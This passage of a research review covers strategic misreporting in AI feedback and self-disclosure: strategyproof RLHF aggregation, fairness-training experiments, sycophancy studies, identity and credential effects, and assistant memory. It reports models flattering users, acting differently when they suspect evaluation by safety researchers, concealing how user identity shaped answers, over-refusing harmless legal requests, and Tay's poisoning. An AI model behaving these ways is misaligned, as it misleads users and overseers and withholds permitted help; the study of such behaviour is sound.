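The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the company adds labelers. The second comes from errors in estimating the labelers' weights, and it grows with the number of labelers. It also has a multiplier that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. If the company doubles the number of labelers, it needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term the same.

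These results also depend on strong assumptions. Rewards have to be weighted sums of features that the company already knows, and the company must be able to set each feature independently. For example, it would have to make the assistant blunter without making it less warm, which is probably impossible beyond a certain point. The method also needs many comparisons from each identified labeler. A paid labeler might supply thousands, but a user who clicks thumbs up twice a month reveals far too little.

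In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study what any strategyproof method must look like, rather than how to estimate preferences. They show that each person must in effect get their favourite result from a menu that depends only on what the others report. In the bluntness example, the other two labelers report 2 and 4, so the one who wants 9 could make the median anything from 2 to 4. An honest report gets him 4, the best result on that menu. Under averaging, he could get anything from 2 to 5.33, but an honest report gets him only 5, so he does better by exaggerating.

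They also describe two strategyproof methods. One is random dictatorship, in which the company picks a labeler at random and follows that person's preferences. A labeler's report matters only if the company picks them, and then honesty gets them exactly what they want. The other is to hold a separate vote on each choice the deployed model will face. The company counts only which side people take, so they gain nothing by exaggerating how much they care.

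Both methods ignore how strongly people feel when combining their wishes. If 51 labelers find gentle wording slightly more pleasant and 49 badly need frank criticism, a majority vote gives everyone the gentle wording. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features.

### Labelers who want influence or pay

Hao and Duan start from a different idea of what labelers want. In their 2024 model, labelers care about how much weight their feedback gets over time. In each round, which might last a week, every labeler reports a probability that one response is better than another. The company later learns from customers' experience which response was actually preferable. It then multiplies each labeler's weight by:

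1 − α × (average squared error)

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the response was better and 0 if it wasn't. The company chooses α, which sets how heavily it penalises errors.

Under this rule, a labeler maximizes his expected weight by reporting honestly. Suppose he believes that a response has a 70% chance of being better. If he reports 0.7, his expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If he exaggerates and reports 1, the expected error is 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. If every question were like this one, an honest labeler would finish with roughly three times the weight of an otherwise identical labeler who always reported 1.

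Hao and Duan prove that the system's average performance approaches that of the best labeler as the rounds go on. Simple averaging doesn't achieve this, because it gives the least accurate labeler as much weight as the most accurate. The median also fails in their model, because labelers who want the company to use their report try to guess where the middle will be, and their reports converge on a number that may match nobody's opinion.

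The median performs well in Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis and badly in Hao and Duan's because the labelers in each want different things. In the first, a labeler cares only whether the finished model suits him, while in the second, he wants the company to use his report, whatever model results. An activist who cares how an assistant discusses politics is more like the first labeler, and a contractor whose pay depends on his standing is more like the second. A company that employs both would need to know more about their motives before choosing a rule.

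The reweighting method also needs a way to find out who was right. In Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, workers want either influence or payment, and they answer factual questions such as whether a certain road is congested. The platform can check their answers afterwards against data from official sources, such as the nearly 40,000 detectors embedded in California's roads. Hao and Duan prove that the method still works if this checking is somewhat unreliable, and they include a version for when only one worker responds in each round. But they acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such data to check answers against.

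No detector can measure how blunt an assistant should be, so the 2024 paper uses customers' experience instead. In practice, labelers are then predicting what customers will like. If a labeler with unusual tastes reported them honestly, his feedback would be given less weight. He could increase its weight by hiding his tastes and predicting the majority's choice. Hao and Duan rule this out by assuming that a labeler's own preference is also his best guess about what customers prefer.

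They also cite research showing that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lie about their demographics, experience or devices in screening questions to get better-paid work. So labelers also engage in strategic self-disclosure, and some attempts to improve feedback could encourage it. If a company gave doctors' ratings more weight on medical questions, labelers without medical training would have a reason to claim a medical degree.

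Payments can also give people a reason to report honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods modelled on Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, which generally charge each participant for the loss that their report causes the others. It also covers peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's and so doesn't need a known right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and Hao and Duan point to complicated billing. A payment also has to be worth more to the labeler than the chance to influence the model, and it might be difficult to offer an activist enough.

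### When labelers are not voting

Many paid labelers are supposed to apply the designers' preferences rather than vote for their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labelers who serve as an extension of the designers from those who provide evidence and those who have authority of their own. It places the labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that used RLHF, in the first group. The OpenAI researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They gave labelers written instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and normally turned away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

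A labeler hired on these terms has little chance of shifting the result towards his own taste. Voting theory applies better when a company asks a cross-section of the public what its assistant should be like. It also applies to ordinary users' ratings if the company treats them as the public's judgment.

Research on strategic feedback has mostly assumed that annotators work under contract. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead develops a way to filter and weight preferences from unvetted users, based on known differences in performance between models. This should catch users who click at random, but strategic users would be harder to catch because they could judge the easy comparisons honestly and misreport only on the questions they care about.

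Careless or unsettled answers can also look like organised voting. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that labelers' inconsistencies leaned systematically in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So a developer who finds a strong slant in the ratings can't assume that anyone intended it.

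### Do people change their choices to train an AI?

In the ultimatum-game studies, people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair splits of money, even though a rejection left both players with nothing. The voting view suggests that they did so for their own benefit. Treiman, Ho and Kool's first published study, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), had people respond to proposals for splitting $10. Each participant played 24 rounds, half with an AI as the proposer and half with another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair.

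In the first experiment, 110 participants were told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. Another 103 were told nothing about training. The training group rejected more unfair offers (d of about 0.36, calculated from the reported statistics), but the groups didn't differ on fair offers. Whether the proposer was an AI or a person made no measurable difference.

Participants could have been acting out of self-interest. Rejecting low offers now might teach the AI to make better ones in the later session, when the bonus would be three times as generous. To test this, the second experiment had 127 people train an AI that they would meet again and 107 train one that only other people would meet, with 101 in a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with effect sizes between 0.6 and 0.7. The two training groups did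 not differ measurably from each other, so the prospect of personal gain seems to have had little or no effect.

The later studies by Treiman and colleagues also count against self-interest as the explanation, because people kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had ended and, in the 2025 follow-up, even when they could have gained by accepting.

A norm of fairness explains these results better, but the researchers didn't ask participants why they rejected the offers. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests in WashU's announcement that participants may just have been following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he says. The 2023 paper raises the possibility that people trained the AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every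 round, which may have made them feel watched and more eager to look principled.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants received a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round came up, or a little over half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so people who would give up half a cent on principle might not give up $50.

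Other experiments found that people did need a personal stake. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money and the other has no say. The dictator chose between two possible splits 30 times. An algorithm learned from those choices and made a 31st, which also had real financial consequences.

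Some dictators learned that the algorithm would also make a decision for a future pair of players. This didn't change their behaviour, even when their own later pay depended on how the future pair did. They became fairer when there was also a 50% chance that their positions would be swapped, so a selfish algorithm might hurt them. But self-interest can't fully explain this, because the change was larger than it would have been if dictators had maximised their expected pay.

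The two games may bring out different feelings. In the ultimatum game, a person who rejects a low offer also punishes the player who made it. In the dictator game, a person who wants to teach an algorithm fairness has to give money to a stranger who has done nothing to anger them or to deserve the money. People may readily teach an AI not to cheat them but be less willing to teach it generosity at their own expense.

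For someone training an assistant, the more relevant norm may be about how assistants should behave. A labeler who enjoys flattery might vote against it because he thinks an assistant should be honest. His votes would then reflect what he approves of rather than what he likes. The strategyproof methods wouldn't correct this, because they remove the gain from misreporting, and he isn't voting this way to gain anything.

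### One user among millions

One objection to the voting view is that a single user among millions has almost no influence. If a million people report how much bluntness they want and the company takes the average, a user who reports 10 instead of 9 raises the average by a millionth of a point. He gains practically nothing by exaggerating, so he may as well be honest. This objection is strong when a company pools many ratings, its users act independently, and they care only about their own results.

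But someone with little influence also has little reason to rate carefully, and may feel less responsible for what the model learns. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When responsibility was more diffuse, people showed less concern for others, and the algorithms they trained favoured selfish decisions. The researchers conclude that changes in incentives don't explain this. Reducing people's influence may therefore change their feedback even when it removes the reason to vote strategically.

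The reply also fails when few people rate the relevant responses. A model may have millions of users but only a few dozen who ask it to criticise poems in Welsh, so one persistent rater could noticeably affect how it criticises them. There are also fewer paid labelers than users, and each contributes much more data.

People can also coordinate their misreports. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations, and users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Hao and Duan note that if a system uses the median of people's reports, and people have single-peaked preferences on a one-dimensional scale, even a coordinated group can't gain by misreporting. Using a median wouldn't have protected Tay, because it wasn't learning a single number from a fixed group of voters. A group can also control the median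 if it submits more than half of the reports, which it might do by opening extra accounts.

Uncoordinated users can also have a large effect if they all misreport in the same direction. If 200,000 out of a million users each overstate the bluntness they want by 2 points, the average rises by 0.4, although no single user moves it noticeably. They don't have to be trying to influence training. A writer who says his draft is a colleague's gets franker criticism straight away, so he has a reason to keep saying it even if his effect on the next model is negligible. If thousands of writers independently do the same, the company will collect thousands of similar false statements, and changing how it combines feedback won't remove the writers' reason for making them.

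## Does what users say about themselves change the answers they get?

Users have a reason to misdescribe themselves only if doing so changes the answers they get. Researchers have tested how language models respond to many kinds of details about a user, from opinions and job titles to race and full names. Most of these details change the answers at least a little. But the change is often not the one the user wanted, and users can sometimes get what they want by honestly rewording their request.

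### Whose draft, and whose opinion

The most direct test of Goedecke's trick is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, where Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. The assistants commented more warmly when the user claimed to have written the text and more coolly when the user denied it. Disowning a text therefore worked on those models, but it may not work on today's assistants, which are several generations newer.

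*AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about flattery from ChatGPT, includes a more recent anecdote that suggests the same thing. One user showed ChatGPT an unstable, hostile character berating somebody, and ChatGPT said that this person had lashed out. When the user said they were the hostile person, ChatGPT praised them for being collected and sharp.

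Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how readily models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Some of this may be flattery, and some may be because the models and the forum have different moral standards. Giving the models the same stories from a bystander's point of view would help to separate the two.

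Posing as a bystander might get people franker answers, but many don't want them. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't take their side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The man who quarrelled with his sister could probably get a more balanced verdict by saying the quarrel was a friend's, but he may prefer the one he gets when he says it's his own.

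Researchers have been able to separate the wording of opinions from their content. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some stated the claim flatly, while others presented it as a belief or a firm conviction, held either by "I" or by "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 prompts, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

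Responses to questions scored close to zero, and responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores for statements rose with the user's certainty. Part of the gap is built into the grading, which penalises excessive agreement, because a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. For the same reason, a user who wants an honest answer has good reason to ask a question.

Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing sycophancy in responses to statements. Their estimates imply the following changes in the odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with leaving the statement alone:

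| Change | Odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| A separate model first turns the statement into a question | 81% lower |
| The responding model turns it into a question, then answers | 62% lower |
| An instruction tells the model not to be sycophantic | 46% lower |
| The model changes "I" to "the user" before answering | 21% lower |

The last row comes from a separate comparison that used only first-person statements. It suggests that changing the grammatical person has little effect by itself, though it doesn't quite test disowning an opinion, since "the user believes" still attributes the opinion to the user. Goedecke's prompt also says that the work is somebody else's and asks for criticism, and any of these changes might have produced the franker reply.

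Attributing an opinion to somebody else can even make a model more deferential. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 openly available models about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. They asked each question alone, with a correct suggestion from the user, and with an incorrect one, wording the suggestions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate with a correct suggestion and least accurate with an incorrect one.

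When the user credited a wrong answer to an unnamed expert, accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than with no suggestion. The drop was smaller when the user wrote "I think the answer is X". A writer who wants harsh criticism might therefore get milder criticism by attributing the work to a distinguished author, although trivia questions are only a rough guide to how models judge prose.

The only wording with a larger effect treated the user and the model as a group. When prompts included "we think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%. This result is harder to interpret because a model could reasonably take the question as a request to repeat the group's view. When the researchers kept "we think" but asked what "you" think, accuracy fell by no more than 16 points.

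### Profiles that fit the question

Users often reveal more than an opinion. An assistant may also have a paragraph about their job, family and tastes, either typed by the user or supplied by the assistant's memory. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether such a profile makes models more sycophantic. They also looked for the origins of sycophancy in companies' training data.

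They counted agreement only when it was inappropriate, meaning that a model endorsed a claim, preference or self-assessment it should have corrected or questioned. They had a language model grade each response using notes on whether the user's claim was sound. Its grades matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

A common explanation for sycophancy is that labelers reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often labelers preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one in three datasets of human comparisons. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many cases, labelers were rewarding agreement with true claims.

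The writer and his draft fall under users' claims about their own actions and work. When nobody could verify such claims, the gap was 8.6 points in HH-RLHF and 7.9 in Chatbot Arena, but −1.5 in Community Alignment. So whether labelers teach a model to praise authors seems to depend on who the labelers are and what the company asks them to judge. In HH-RLHF, labelers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, which may have encouraged them to side with the user.

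Companies also use language models as judges in place of labelers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judges rewarded the opposite qualities. The researchers picked 20 qualities because they were likely to encourage inappropriate agreement, so the experiment shows that well-meant instructions can encourage flattery but doesn't measure how often they do.

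To test the effect of profiles, the researchers used 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 invented people and designed to get a model to agree. They sent these to 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Before a message, they gave the model a profile of the person it was written for, someone else's profile, a long conversation, or nothing. The conversations ran to 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or very roughly 24,000 words.

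| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the same person's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then unrelated technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Unrelated technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

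The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by very different amounts, such as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) and medium-stakes ones (6.94).

A false profile may still affect the answers, even though somebody else's profile had little effect. The models had no information about which profiles were true, so they could respond only to how well a profile fitted the message. The mismatched profiles came from people with unrelated concerns, whereas strategic users choose descriptions that fit. A layman usually claims to be a doctor just before asking a medical question, so his claim may work much like a matching profile.

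A fitting profile made the models more agreeable, so a writer in Goedecke's position, who wants criticism, may do better by saying less about himself. He can do this without lying, by leaving out his hopes for the draft and the years he spent on it. He can also say that he is open to disagreement. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from people who seemed very open to it.

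These messages were designed to provoke flattery, and the people were invented. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions, but they don't show how often assistants flatter real users.

### Race and gender, stated or inferred

Recommendations can change with a user's identity even when the user has expressed no opinion. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025) asked several popular consumer models for recommendations, using prompts that either stated or hinted that the user belonged to one of four American racial groups. The models gave racially stereotyped recommendations in both cases, and the effect of identity was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

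If hints about race are enough to produce stereotyped answers, people can't avoid those answers just by leaving out their race. But real accounts may contain weaker hints than researchers' prompts do. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues tested real accounts by having people ask their own chatbots 13 standard questions and send back the answers. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in April and May 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The ChatGPT users all used GPT-4o mini, and everyone turned personalisation on.

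Most of the 22 comparisons between groups showed no statistically significant difference. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Those last two differences could raise legal questions, because American law restricts discrimination in advertising for credit and housing. Film recommendations hardly varied by race or gender.

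Wang and colleagues got very different results when they reproduced an earlier method that adds an explicit reminder of the user's identity to the question. GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time when the prompt asked it to keep in mind that the user was Black, and 6% of the time when the user was described as White. It recommended the film to only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, 200 of whom were Black. With a similar reminder about gender, it recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no man.

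A model may reasonably treat "keep in mind that I am Black" as a request to use the fact, so these answers aren't straightforward evidence of bias. The accounts in the field study may also have contained little sign of the user's race. Still, belonging to a group made little difference to most answers, while mentioning it next to the question could change an answer completely, so users have good reason to think strategically about what they disclose.

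Users also disagree about whether they want answers to take account of their race. Wang and colleagues surveyed another 1,200 people about 60 possible requests. Black respondents wanted answers that did so for 16.7% of the requests, compared with 11.1% for White respondents. They also worried more about stereotyped answers (6.4 out of 10, against 3.6) and overly generic ones (6.2 against 4.8). Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because people who mention their race risk a stereotyped answer, while people who don't may get one meant for somebody else.

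In the field study, users who said nothing about themselves got very similar answers. Of 387 ChatGPT users who got usable cuisine recommendations, 378 got both Italian and Mexican, and four got Ethiopian. A user who wants Ethiopian food can say so, which tells the assistant more about what she wants than her race would. It is harder for her to say what she wants when she is looking for suggestions she hasn't already thought of.

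Users can't rely on the assistant to say whether their identity affected an answer. Kantharuban and colleagues found that models' replies concealed the influence of the user's identity. In the field study, ChatGPT told 39% of the people who had entered their name in its settings that it didn't know their name. People who want to find out whether a disclosure matters have to ask the same question with and without it, and few are likely to do this often enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. Many will act on their own informal theories of how the assistant works, as users of recommender systems do.

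### When the model recognises a name

A well-known name alone may give a model a great deal of information about a user. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce, tested whether this changes how models behave. The study compared 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans.

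The researchers ran the tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which adds a logged-in user's email address to the text the model reads. They gave the model each person's email address and a short memory note with a name and affiliation or job. Claude's tasks, each with about 100 items, were to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate whether it could solve hard problems, grade other responses and handle requests that might be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Sonnet 5 did the rest. None of these tasks called for an answer that depended on the user.

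On average, fame in AI made little difference. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than with ordinary users, and it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem as 1.5 points lower. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These changes were too consistent to be chance, but no user would notice them in a single conversation. Unknown people with the same employers had smaller effects in the same direction.

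For some individuals the changes were much larger. One Anthropic researcher's identity lowered Claude's confidence about its own behaviour by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. On potentially harmful requests, Claude showed 7.3 points less suspicion than average towards one well-known figure and 14 points more towards another, though it refused famous AI figures outright about as often as it refused everyone else. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

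The Anthropic researcher's result barely changed when Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with Claude's reasoning turned off, so luck doesn't explain it, even though at least one of 280 identities would stand out by chance. They also ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The average changes went in the same direction, but different identities stood out, and the Anthropic researcher ranked 45th.

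A broader comparison covered 24 models from six families but only five identities: the same researcher, two unknown people with Anthropic addresses and two with ordinary Gmail addresses. Compared with the Gmail identities, the researcher's identity lowered 22 models' confidence, significantly in 16. It also lowered the grades from 21 models when the response was presented one way (significantly in 13) and from 22 when it was presented the other way (significantly in 12).

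Zhong and colleagues also tested descriptions of unknown people's work, which are more relevant to ordinary users than famous names. They invented 32 employees of leading AI companies and described each in turn as doing general engineering, measuring models' abilities, and testing models for bad behaviour. The last description lowered Claude's confidence about its own behaviour by 3.82 points, more than the average famous name did.

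Stated expertise and a recognised name seem to work in different ways. With some of the invented employees, up to 48% of responses included reasoning in which Claude mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and up to 25% included reasoning that mentioned who the user was. In the main experiment, these figures were 1.5% and 0.84%. When the researchers turned reasoning off, the effect of stated expertise fell to 1.70 points, 45% of its original size, while the famous names kept 80–83% of their effect.

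A job description seems to matter partly through the model's reasoning, and a developer who reads that reasoning can often see its influence. The influence of a recognised name is much harder to see there. However, most of these measurements concern what Claude predicts about itself or how it grades a response, so they don't show whether stating a profession gets a user a better or more detailed answer.

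### Claiming a profession

In Seo and colleagues' experiment, claiming expertise hardly affected whether models accepted the user's answer. Users called themselves experts in the relevant field, experts in another field, or not experts at all, and accuracy differed by at most two percentage points. How sure users sounded mattered more. Earlier studies found larger effects of authority, and Seo and colleagues suggest this is partly because those studies included questions with debatable answers. Deferring to a specialist makes less sense when a question has one correct answer.

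Laypeople who pose as doctors want more detail or fewer warnings, not agreement with their diagnosis. An experiment with one-word answers can't measure detail or warnings, so it doesn't show that posing as a doctor is useless.

An assistant may also be more likely to refuse a request when the user mentions working in law. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models that a law firm or court could run on its own computers: Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Apertus. The researchers took 1,000 harmless requests that touch on violence, sex, crime and similar subjects, and added a sentence saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. Refusals rose significantly in Llama, Gemma and Apertus. Qwen refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without the sentence, and adding it made little difference.

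The supreme-court claim usually led to more refusals than the defence-lawyer claim. With Gemma and Apertus, both claims led to more refusals than a prompt telling the model to ignore its restrictions. The researchers then asked the models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, with and without the supreme-court claim.

| Model | English: refusals without → with the claim | French | German |
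|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that requests about crime are already close to what models learn to refuse, and that adding a claim of authority is enough to trigger a refusal. The size of the effect varies so much between models and languages that a user could hardly predict it. These models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, which may handle a lawyer's introduction better. Still, the results are evidence that stating a credential can make a model less helpful, and an honest lawyer using one of these models might have reason to leave out her profession.

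False claims can succeed in other settings. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Follow-Up Effect* that unverified statements from customers can sway language models that decide routine requests such as refunds.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. It asks Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that would be best overall. If the possible harm is great enough, Claude should refuse even if very few of those people would misuse the answer. Claude can be more open about drug doses when it has good evidence that a user is a doctor, but it should remember that some people pose as professionals to get around its limits.

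OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a chain of command, which ranks instructions by where they come from so that its models can prioritise and reconcile them. A user who types that he is the app's developer is still sending a user's message, so the claim doesn't give him a developer's authority. The ranking doesn't settle whether to believe a user who says he is a doctor, because that is a claim about the user rather than an instruction.

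### How many people do this

Under a rule like Anthropic's, the weight a claim deserves depends on how many people make it falsely. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the maximum dose of a drug, and 100 of them are doctors who all say so. If 25 of the other 900 also claim to be doctors, 80% of the claims are true. If 300 do, only 25% are true. A cautious model should then give the claim much less weight, so real doctors would get worse answers because other people pretended to be doctors.

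Noshin and colleagues give some idea of how common the practice is. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. Using keyword searches, they estimated that about 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Such searches can miss relevant comments and pick up irrelevant ones. Their search terms also favoured posts about flattery, so the figure is a poor guide to ChatGPT users in general.

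Most of the methods these users described don't involve lying about themselves. They gave the assistant a role, such as a rigorous instructor or a critical colleague. Some asked it to point out their blind spots. Others asked questions without hinting at the answer they hoped for, which fits Dubois and colleagues' experimental findings. One user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of mentioning that they had felt unwell after eating one. Omitting that detail is also strategic disclosure, and the assistant might need to know it.

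A few people pretended to be somebody else, mainly to test ChatGPT. One was the user who played the hostile character. Another posed as someone with schizophrenia, without naming the condition, to see whether ChatGPT would reinforce delusions, and reported that it reinforced them and made them worse. These users wanted to learn how the assistant treats other people rather than get better answers for themselves, but their conversations still contain false self-descriptions.

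None of these studies measures how often people describe themselves falsely in real chats. The survey of participants in the music-player experiment offers only a loose comparison, because they mostly described clicking and skipping rather than lying. Chat records alone would not be enough, because they usually do not show whether a person's claims were true. Researchers could look for contradictions, such as a person claiming to be a nurse in one chat and an accountant in another, but they would miss everyone who pretends consistently and wrongly include people who share an account or ask on behalf of a friend. A better estimate would need volunteers to donate their conversations and privately identify which statements about themselves were untrue.

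## Is what users say about themselves kept and learned from?

Suppose a layman says he is a doctor, gets a detailed answer about his mother's blood pressure tablets and ends the conversation. His claim can do lasting harm only if the assistant remembers it or the company trains a model on the conversation. Researchers have measured what assistants remember and how it affects later answers. Much less is public about training, and the main evidence is companies' own descriptions of their practices.

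### From a remark to a stored fact

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory systems usually work. A language model reads a conversation and extracts short statements from it, such as "User is a doctor", which the system stores. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves the statements that seem relevant and inserts them into the model's prompt along with the question. One way to find them is to turn the stored statements and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the statements closest to the question.

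Many assistants appear to receive a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation, rather than a selection chosen for that conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This is based on the hidden instructions that companies give their assistants, which people have extracted.

The layman claimed to be a doctor to get more detail about one drug, but the note records only that he is a doctor, and the model may read it months later when he asks about his own chest pain. An honest request could lead to the same false note if someone asks for an answer written as if for a doctor and the extraction step drops the "as if".

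ChatGPT's memory now depends less on what a user asks it to keep. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, the first version, launched in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reads across many past chats and compiles what seems useful. The 2026 version is built on this process and also revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one.

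A passing remark can therefore enter memory long after the user made it. A process that reads many chats might also detect signs that a claim may be false, such as a self-described doctor repeatedly asking what common drugs are for. OpenAI's listed aims for good memory are to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. Detecting false claims isn't among them, and a system could fully meet all three while remembering a false claim.

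### What ChatGPT saved about its users

The best evidence of what a commercial assistant stores comes from people who donated their records. Under European data protection law, users can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users who had done this, mostly in Europe and the United States. Of the 80, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. All the entries came from the older system of saved notes, so they don't show what dreaming would have kept.

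ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without a detectable request. The researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and linked only 84 entries to them. The search may have missed requests worded differently, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. ChatGPT can therefore save a layman's claim to be a doctor without being asked to remember it.

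About 52% of the entries described something psychological, such as an emotion, a belief or a wish. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of these entries, and nearly every user with any memories had at least one desire recorded. ChatGPT's memory therefore contains inferred preferences as well as biographical facts, and a user who misstates his goals can distort it as much as one who misstates his job.

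Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories ChatGPT had stored for 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was to avoid saving sensitive details unless the user asked. This figure is less certain than the others because it relies on GPT-4o's labels for personal data, which matched the researchers' own in only 74% of a sample.

The paper also reports that 84% of memory entries were "directly grounded" in what users had said. This figure is the average share of words in an entry that also appeared in the user's past messages or in earlier entries. On average, only 47% of the words appeared in the message that triggered the entry. In a separate check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the entries directly or in other words. It rated 14% as logical inferences and the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, partly because it had no access to users' uploaded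 files.

A memory entry can match what the user said and still be false. If a layman types "I'm a doctor", the entry "User is a doctor" counts as fully grounded. An entry can also be true with little support. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated this entry weakly supported, since the request could have been for somebody else, but it is probably correct. To measure truth, researchers would have to ask the donors which entries were right, then compare the accuracy of entries based on plain statements with that of entries based on guesses.

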